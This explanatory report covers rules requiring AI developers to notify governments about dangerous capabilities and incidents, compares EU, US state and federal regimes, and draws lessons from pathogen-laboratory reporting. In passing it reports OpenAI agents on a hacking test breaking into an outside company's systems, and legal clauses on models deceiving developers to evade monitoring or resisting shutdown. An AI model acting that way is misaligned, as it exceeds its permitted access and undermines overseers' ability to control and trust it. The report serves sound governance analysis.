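# What government notification at dangerous AI capability thresholds can realistically achieve

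## What does it mean to notify a government that an AI system has become dangerous?

In AI governance, notification means telling a public body that an AI system has gained a dangerous ability or has done something dangerous. The basic reason for it is that a company can study its own model for months before outsiders see it, and officials who want to know what the model can do mostly have to ask. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early plan for regulating the most capable models, included reporting to government as one of three building blocks, along with safety standards and enforcement.

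President Biden wrote a version of this into an executive order the same year. The order applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers had to report to the federal government: details of training, the results of safety tests, and the name of whoever held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The next administration rescinded the order, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have reporting rules. A limit set in operations is called a compute threshold, and the law uses it as a proxy for a model's ability. Statutes use such thresholds, with varying details, to define "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest models.

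### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which new duties begin. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most such thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies that set out what developers watch for and how they will respond. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Few thresholds are numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively.

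A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so that its developer can judge whether it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI ran several in the summer of 2026 on Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, and one way a model can reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Astra scored 100% on one existing benchmark, but the company worried that the model had seen the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Based on these results and expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026)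 that the model met the Critical threshold.

A threshold notice informs a government that a model has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold, whether or not any harm has occurred. Google DeepMind (2025) described a voluntary notice, saying it would "aim to share information" with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That wording would not call for a notice if a model reached a critical level but the company considered its safeguards adequate.

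A threshold notice sends a finding to a named agency under a rule or an agreement, and a public announcement can easily be mistaken for one. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in which it said that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and promised to work with government agencies on testing. This was not a threshold notice, because OpenAI addressed it to the public and the security community.

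An incident report notifies a government that something has gone wrong, such as a theft, a loss of control or an injury. One example would be a message telling an agency about the Hugging Face incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into an outside company's systems. Some proposals are broader, and Kolt and colleagues would also include near misses, in which no harm occurred.

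*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator can define reportable incidents by their outcomes, such as damage to life or property, and so learn about dangers that nobody had listed in advance. A threshold rule can alert a government earlier, but only to dangers that someone has already imagined, written down and devised a test for.

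### Notifying and asking permission

A duty to notify leaves the decision with the developer. After notifying the government, the developer may continue training the model or release it, unless another law lets an official stop it. If the developer instead needs permission, it must wait until the government agrees, so an overworked agency that never replies has in effect refused, whereas under a notification rule the developer could proceed without a reply.

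Anderljung and colleagues distinguish reporting, which lets regulators see what the industry is doing, from licensing, which is a way to secure compliance. They observe that airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks all need licences. For AI, they consider licences justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Licensed industries usually have to report regularly as well, so a permission regime tends to include notification, though a government can require notification without requiring permission.

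*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts eight companies that state conditions for halting development and nine that do so for deployment. These are promises about the company's own conduct, and the company judges when it has met them. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026 because that work fell short of its new security controls, then restarted a large training run on August 28 once it was satisfied with the changes. An official who received a notice about such a model could not tell from the notice alone whether work had stopped.

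### What notices are for

Advocates claim four benefits for notification, and the benefits call for rather different kinds of notice.

The most concrete benefit of notification is time for defenders to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a system modeled on cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix exists. In the AI version, a "finder", often the developer, reports a dangerous ability to a coordinator inside government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", such as an agency that can harden the electricity grid or companies that make DNA to order and can screen what customers ask for. The head start lasts only while hostile actors either do not know the ability exists or cannot get a model that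 has it.

Anderljung and colleagues collected cases that show how long it took for others to obtain or match a new model. Users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of its restricted release. DeepMind had a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. An open copy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took roughly two years to appear. The cases are old, and the researchers warn that they may not be typical. Still, a week is enough time to restrict some accounts, and two years might be enough to rebuild a screening system.

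Notices can also supply evidence for policy. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* quotes a Politico interview in which US Representative Ted Lieu said that fear of advanced models might be justified, but that he could not legislate on fear alone and wanted a specific danger for the law to prevent. Kolt and colleagues give a European example of the same problem. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. Delay matters least for this benefit, because a notice that arrives too late to help defenders can still inform a statute.

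A third purpose of notification is to let officials intervene before a model is released or trained further. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without such visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for whistleblower protection. It acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Early notice is also useful only to the extent that officials have the power and the will to act on it.

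Finally, notification could put pressure on the developer. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a duty to report safety results could deter companies from speeding up at the expense of safety. Bommasani and colleagues describe a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better practices because outsiders can see and check who has fallen behind.

That mechanism depends on publicity, but a public announcement also informs attackers, which removes the defenders' head start. A confidential notice preserves the head start but puts little public pressure on anyone. Bommasani and colleagues partly address this conflict by proposing to publish general facts about a risk and give the specifics early to those who can fix the problem. Still, a legislature that wants all four benefits probably needs more than one kind of message.

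### The five links

Whatever the purpose, a threshold notice achieves nothing unless five things happen in order:

1. The developer detects the capability.
2. The developer classifies it as reportable.
3. The developer sends the notice.
4. The receiver, meaning the public body to which the notice goes, understands it.
5. Someone acts.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* identifies gaps throughout this chain: in evaluation (tests are poor, and there is no agreement on which abilities are dangerous), in reporting (there are reasons to stay silent), in coordination within government, and in defence (no agency is clearly responsible for newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own).

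Detecting a dangerous capability and classifying it are separate steps that can happen weeks apart. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had results strong enough to say that it could not rule out the Critical threshold for Astra. On September 1, 25 days later, it said that the model met the threshold. A law that requires notice when a model "has reached" a threshold would have started the notice period in September, while one that uses "may have reached" would have started it in August. If the wording is vague, companies that fear penalties for silence may report everything and overwhelm the recipient, while companies unsure of their legal protection may report nothing.

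The fourth and fifth links depend on the government. Kolt and colleagues write that a receiver needs the security to protect what it learns, the technical competence to interpret it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Security also affects the third link, because a developer that expects its secrets to leak has a reason not to send them.

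Some illustrative arithmetic shows why the weakest link deserves most of the attention. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that each link works or fails independently of the others. If every link works 80% of the time, the whole chain works with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

so a system whose every part looks respectable fails two times in three. Now let four links work 95% of the time and the fifth only 20%:

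0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16.

The links average 0.8 in both chains, but the second chain succeeds half as often. Making its four good links perfect would raise its probability of success only to 0.20, while raising the bad link to 0.8 would raise it to about 0.65.

In practice, the links are surely not independent. Suppose that four in five developers detect, classify and send without fail, and the fifth does none of these. The first three links together then succeed 80% of the time instead of 51%, and the whole chain succeeds 51% of the time instead of 33%. But every missing notice is now one that the same careless company should have sent, and that may be the company officials most need to hear from.

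### Why biosecurity is the comparison

AI reporting rules are too new to have much of a record, but rules on dangerous biology have existed for decades and address a similar problem. The knowledge in both fields is dual-use. Research on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine designer or an attacker, and a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. The people being regulated also hold most of the expertise. Under US policies on risky experiments, scientists must judge whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that their own work will produce a more infectious pathogen, as *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes, and AI rules similarly rely on developers' judgement of their own models. In both fields, the danger can also appear partway through the research, before there is a product to inspect.

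AI models are harder to list and inspect than pathogens. A government can list a dangerous pathogen, find out who holds it and send an inspector to check the freezer, although a thief could still take a tiny sample and grow more. Model weights are a file that someone can copy perfectly while leaving the original in place, and once they are public no inspector can collect the copies. A model's abilities, unlike those of anthrax, also change with the tools and techniques that people add to it. A model that tested below a threshold in March may be above it by June without any retraining, so a fixed list of dangerous models is much less useful than a list of dangerous microbes.

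AI and biology also differ in how research is funded. Much US oversight of biology works through the terms of federal grants, and privately funded research generally falls outside it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Frontier AI developers are mostly private companies that do not depend on such grants, so the government largely lacks this means of control over them. However, an AI regulator would have fewer organisations to oversee. In 2022 the US register of dangerous pathogens included 187 organisations with laboratories at the second-highest level of containment, compared with the twelve AI companies that have published safety frameworks.

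Most of the evidence comes from three biological regimes. One is the US select agent programme, which the federal health and agriculture departments run together under statute. It requires anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin to register, accept inspection and report thefts, losses and releases. These reports closely resemble AI incident reports. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service found no other federal oversight of laboratory safety and security with enforceable legal penalties.

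The policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) are similar to threshold notices because, since 2012, they have required special review of federally funded life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A broader version was due to take effect in May 2025, but Executive Order 14292 ordered a replacement that month. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the government has since barred federal support for defined types of dangerous gain-of-function research and set up risk-based oversight for other work.

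The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak or other event on its territory may amount to an international health emergency. Here the party that has a reason to hide the event is a state, and the WHO has no power to enter the country without its consent.

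## What must AI developers report today, and to whom?

As of December 2026, two laws in the European Union and the United States require AI developers to report to a government: the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, and two bills in Congress would create federal duties. Most of these rules depend on how much computation a developer uses or whether an incident has already happened. If a test shows only that a model could do something dangerous, the developer usually doesn't legally have to notify the government. Whether officials learn of the result depends mainly on what the company has promised.

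### The European Union

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's condition for this category, or of learning that it will. In practice, a model usually meets the condition when its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in the American laws. Developers budget for computation well in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before training finishes.

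Formally, the condition concerns general capability. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model above the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. The developer must show in its notice that the model meets the condition, but it can do so with a compute figure alone, without saying whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

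Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply, sets deadlines in days. They run from the moment the developer learns of its model's involvement:

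- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm.

Signatories also promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they release it, and to update the report if they have reason to doubt that the risks are still acceptable. This is the closest thing to a threshold notice now in force. However, the report isn't due until release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before sending one. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act itself and show in some other way that they do.

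The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which in all three states means companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Several of the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year.

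The central duty is to report critical safety incidents. The three states use the same definition, which New York's legislators wrote into the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the state's RAISE Act. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
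2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

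If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt, the injury conditions would exclude the theft from the definition. Of the four clauses, only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. That clause covers something the model has done, so a laboratory result showing that a model could design a pathogen would not count either.

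California requires developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the office must also produce an anonymized yearly summary.

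These reports can contain little detail, because a developer could satisfy the content rule with four sentences. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. It also says that one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

#### Summaries of risk from internal use

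SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office collects these summaries and the incident reports through one confidential portal, linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The summaries are the main way for an American government to learn about unreleased models under a binding rule.

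These summaries are a weak substitute for a threshold notice, however. If a model crosses a threshold the day after the developer submits a summary, the state may not learn of it for three months. The developer can also choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing the office in writing, whereas New York and Illinois require the recipient to agree. The law requires a summary of any assessment but doesn't specify what it must contain, so the company decides how much to write about a worrying result.

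#### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed a rather different bill in 2025, and the governor agreed to sign it in return for amendments. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. The biggest remaining difference in reporting is the deadline. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they either determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

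A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' reports. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade and will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, which the agency that receives reports in California lacks. The statute lets the new office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. New York could arguably use this power, without passing another law, to create the first binding American requirement that developers notify the government when a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold, although a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

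Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Incident reporting starts in 2027, and the requirement to publish a safety framework starts in 2028.

The maximum fines are modest. In New York they are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, gives the same figures for Illinois. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for counting as large. New York's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although every frontier developer must report incidents. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore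 train a frontier model and illegally hide an incident without facing that fine.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. This may be why none of the laws lists dangerous capabilities. Instead, they require large developers to publish how they define and assess their own capability thresholds and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments. None requires a developer to tell the state when a model crosses one of those thresholds.

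### The federal rule that President Trump revoked

The United States briefly had a broader rule under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their test results to the Department of Commerce whether or not anything had gone wrong, so a finding of dangerous capability would have reached the department.

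In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no federal reporting duty has replaced it.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with several colleagues. It is the more developed of the two federal proposals. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, but the bill would override the states' own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

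The FRONTIER Act uses the states' definition of a critical safety incident but removes the injury conditions. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The Act would require little more information in a report than California does, unless the Under Secretary adds requirements by regulation.

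The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and lets the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so in a few years a model may match one that needs 10^26 operations today while staying below the threshold, and its developer would not have to report it.

A capability finding could reach the government by one other route, a licensed outside verifier. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one, and it would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" led the verifier to decide that an earlier finding that the company was controlling its risks adequately no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. A model could therefore become far more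 dangerous without triggering a supplemental report, as long as the verifier still thought the safeguards sufficient.

### Representative Moran's bill

Of these laws and bills, only the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in themselves. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Developers would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that something reportable has occurred.

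The list covers three kinds of capability. The first could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure, at a scale, speed or sophistication that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The second helps people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons to a degree they otherwise could not. The third speeds up or automates AI research, with serious implications for security.

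Moran's bill also covers attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, thefts and credible attempted thefts of model weights, and near misses in which the developer's safeguards played no part in preventing harm. For instance, a developer would have to report a case in which a disaster didn't happen only because the user had no bad intentions.

A report would describe the capability or event, when the developer discovered it, any known cause and the likely effect on security. The developer would update the report as it learned more. The Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise.

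In return, developers would get unusual protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that sent it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use a report to respond to the danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone who found the same facts independently could sue over them. A company that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million a day.

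The drafting leaves large questions open. The phrase "could materially enable" is broad enough that a cautious lawyer might report every new frontier model, since the best ones already find serious software flaws. The clause on AI research is much narrower because it applies only when a model shows the ability "when unprompted". A model that speeds up research because engineers tell it to might not count, though companies normally use models that way. The duty would also apply only to models Commerce had designated. If Commerce designated them by name, a new, secret model would escape the duty until officials learned of it, so the regulation would need to set a threshold that covered new models automatically.

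Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists that bill as H.R. 9925, pending in a House committee. Both bills lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an appetite for strict AI regulation among members of the next Congress, but notes that a bill would have to survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

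### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Receiver | Required content | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice of a model (in force) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 weeks | European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Officials must protect trade secrets; the Commission publishes a list of models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
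| EU AI Act, incidents (in force) | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant facts and possible corrective measures | Officials must protect trade secrets | Same as above |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation |
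| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | Exempt from public records law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
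| Internal-use summaries in the three states | Calendar | Every 3 months, or another schedule | Same office or agency as for incidents | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Exempt from public records law | Same as for incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident, with no injury needed for theft of weights or loss of control | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Same as California, plus anything added by regulation | Only staff who need to know | $1 million a day |
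| Moran's bill | Dangerous capability, evasion of control, theft of weights or near miss | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | Description, date of discovery, causes, effect on security | Exempt from public records law; barred as evidence against the sender | $2 million a day |

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also require a report to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

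The penalties differ more than the deadlines. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue sends its first required report 30 days late. New York could fine it up to $1 million, the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $30 million, and Moran's bill would allow up to $60 million. A fine of 3% of revenue under the EU's Act would be $600 million.

### What companies have promised

The main commitments to report capabilities are in the companies' safety frameworks, and they vary considerably in strength. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's second safety level. This is notification at a capability threshold, because it depends on what the model can do and applies even if the stronger protections work well.

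It still left room for argument. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it applied the stronger protections as a precaution, saying it had not determined that the model had reached the dangerous level of ability but could not rule it out. A strict reader could have concluded that the model did not yet "require" the protections.

Google DeepMind's 2025 pledge to "aim to share information" was weaker, since good safeguards would remove the reason to notify. OpenAI's April 2025 framework provided for publishing test results and for outside testing. OpenAI later offered to work with government agencies on testing one model, Astra.

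State laws give these promises some legal force. The RAISE Act and California law both require large frontier developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and allow fines if they don't. Breaking a framework's firm promise to notify the government at a capability threshold could therefore violate state law. But the laws don't require companies to make such a promise, and a company can change or drop one whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise to "aim to" do something would also be hard to enforce. The laws will probably lead careful companies to word their pledges more loosely, when a regulator would want firmer ones.

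### Government reviews before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as ArcaMax reported. Officials would see what a participating developer's model could do before the public got access, which is more than a threshold notice would give them. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the government was close to a final framework, but that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary.

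The administration has meanwhile opposed the state laws that create binding duties. DWT describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and considers New York's and California's laws likely targets. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless finds an emerging consensus among state and international rules, centred on published safety frameworks. These frameworks tell the public how a company manages risk, so wider agreement on them would not necessarily lead companies to notify the government when a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold.

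In China, rules from 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Since November 2025, most network operators have also had four hours to report a relatively major cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. These rules apply when a company launches a public service or has a cybersecurity incident, so a model that stays inside the company could become dangerous without triggering either.

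### Which rules would have covered Astra?

OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking shows how these rules would work on a real case.

SB 53 was in force, but the finding was not a critical safety incident. California would have learned of it through the next quarterly summary, and only if OpenAI treated it as part of an assessment of risk from internal use. In Europe, the Commission would have learned from a compute-based notice that OpenAI was training a very large model, but nothing about hacking. The Code's more detailed report was not due until release. If New York's and Illinois's laws had already been in force, the summaries would have gone to two more recipients, but the warning would have come no earlier.

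The FRONTIER Act would not have required OpenAI to do anything in response to the finding. OpenAI's outside verifier might have had to report, but only after deciding that the new ability undermined its previous assessment.

Moran's bill would have required a notice, assuming that Commerce had designated Astra. The deadline would have been September 8 if counted from OpenAI's conclusion on September 1. But the bill covers capabilities that "could" enable serious attacks and requires only a reasonable belief. The results behind OpenAI's more tentative statement of August 7 may therefore have been enough to require notice, which would put the deadline at August 14 or earlier. OpenAI would have made the first judgement about which date applied.

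## What has compulsory reporting achieved in laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens?

American laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola and other select agents have had to report thefts, losses and releases since 2003. The reports have helped officials find missing packages and follow up accidents, but outsiders exposed some of the worst failures. Laboratories now file many more reports than they did at first. The government also licenses and inspects these laboratories, so it is hard to say how much the reports themselves have improved safety.

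### How the programme works

The Federal Select Agent Program covers a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, including the microbes that cause anthrax and smallpox, the poison ricin and the foot-and-mouth virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, oversees the agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals and plants. The two share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals.

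A laboratory can usually tell from a list whether the rules apply to it, but the list covers only dangers that officials already know about. In *Catching bugs*, a study of the programme's lessons for AI regulation, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) find the programme weak on engineered pathogens, which could be worse than anything on the list. They prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list but also requires a licence for other potentially dangerous pathogen research.

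Registration amounts to getting a licence. Applicants list the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the holder must normally renew at least every three years. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, including universities, companies and public health laboratories. Registration can be slow, and one of the seven applications the programme approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

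The FBI checks each applicant's records for legal bars to access, such as a serious criminal conviction. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The checks excluded 18 applicants that year. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and they can arrive unannounced. Laboratories also need permission before transferring an agent or doing certain experiments. An earlier review in CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* found that 20–30% of final inspection reports missed a 30-day target. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 88% of its reports within its target of 30 business days.

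### What happens after an accident

The programme defines a theft as unauthorised removal of an agent and a loss as a failure to account for one. A release is an agent's escape past its containment equipment or an event that exposes a worker to it, so a needle-stick injury counts even if the agent never leaves the building.

The laboratory must contact the programme within 24 hours, even if it isn't sure that a reportable event has occurred. It must name the agent, estimate the quantity, give the time and place, and list the police or health agencies it has told. For a release, it must also say how many people may have been exposed, what the hazards are and what it has done about them. It must then submit a full form within seven days, which makes these requirements much more demanding than those in California's AI law.

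The health department's inspector general describes what officials do next in HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018):

1. They log the report and decide whether a theft, loss or release really occurred. If not, they tell the laboratory and close the file.
2. They look for causes, and may send inspectors.
3. For a theft or loss, they review security, notify the FBI if appropriate and check that the laboratory has contacted the police. For a release, they check that it has contacted the relevant health agencies.
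4. They send a signed letter that sets out the causes and what the laboratory should fix. The laboratory must reply.
5. They keep the file open until the reply satisfies them, and may inspect again.

Officials can agree a corrective plan with a laboratory, suspend all or part of its registration, or revoke it. They can also refer the case to investigators who can impose fines, and tell the FBI about possible crimes. They used these powers sparingly in 2024. One laboratory entered a corrective plan, officials referred one for a possible fine, and none lost its registration.

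Hospitals and testing laboratories must also notify the programme when they identify a select agent in a sample, and say what they did with the material. The programme received 1,484 of these notices in 2024. They resemble AI threshold notices because they are required even when nothing has gone wrong. An unregistered laboratory must then destroy the agent, transfer it to a registered laboratory or register itself. Unlike a duty only to notify, the rule therefore settles in advance what should happen after the notice.

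### More reports, few illnesses

In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Nobody fell ill from these incidents. Between February 2003 and the end of 2006, it received 83 reports and confirmed five releases, which made seven laboratory workers ill. These earlier figures come from reports to Congress that CDC (2017) made public after a freedom of information request.

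In those early reports, a "confirmed" release generally meant one that made someone ill. The table applies the same test to later years and includes a few cases of infected animals. The 2020 figures come from the joint *Report to Congress* (2021) by the US agriculture and health departments (USDA and HHS).

| Period | Reports of theft, loss or release | Confirmed releases |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 to December 2006 | 83 | 5 |
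| 2007 | 71 | 1 |
| 2008 | 116 | 2 |
| 2009 | 243 | 1 |
| 2010 | 275 | 3 |
| 2011 | 247 | 1 |
| 2012 | 247 | 0 |
| 2020 | 171 | 1 |
| 2024 | 282 | 0 |

Reports rose from roughly 21 a year in the early period to 282 in 2024, while confirmed releases never exceeded three a year. The counting rules changed slightly, but not enough to explain the increase. People probably became readier to report, because illnesses should have risen too if the laboratories had simply become more dangerous. The CDC also attributes the increase to greater awareness of the rules.

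In 2024 the programme judged that 231 releases had exposed workers to an agent, and laboratories provided medical checks, monitoring or preventive treatment to 945 people. None of these releases would have counted as confirmed under the old usage, because nobody got sick. Comparing "five confirmed releases" with zero in 2024 might therefore still give readers the wrong idea of what goes on in these laboratories.

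Most losses turn out to be errors in the records. Of the nine losses in 2024, eight were record-keeping errors, and in the other case the laboratory found the missing agent. In earlier cases, three laboratories couldn't account for infected mice, and investigators concluded that other mice had eaten them or that staff had mistakenly sterilised them along with the bedding.

### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever and sometimes infects the nervous system. She had helped with an experiment that turned the bacterium into a fine mist, and became infected while cleaning the experiment's chamber. She was an experienced microbiologist, but she had no training in *Brucella* and no authorisation to work with it.

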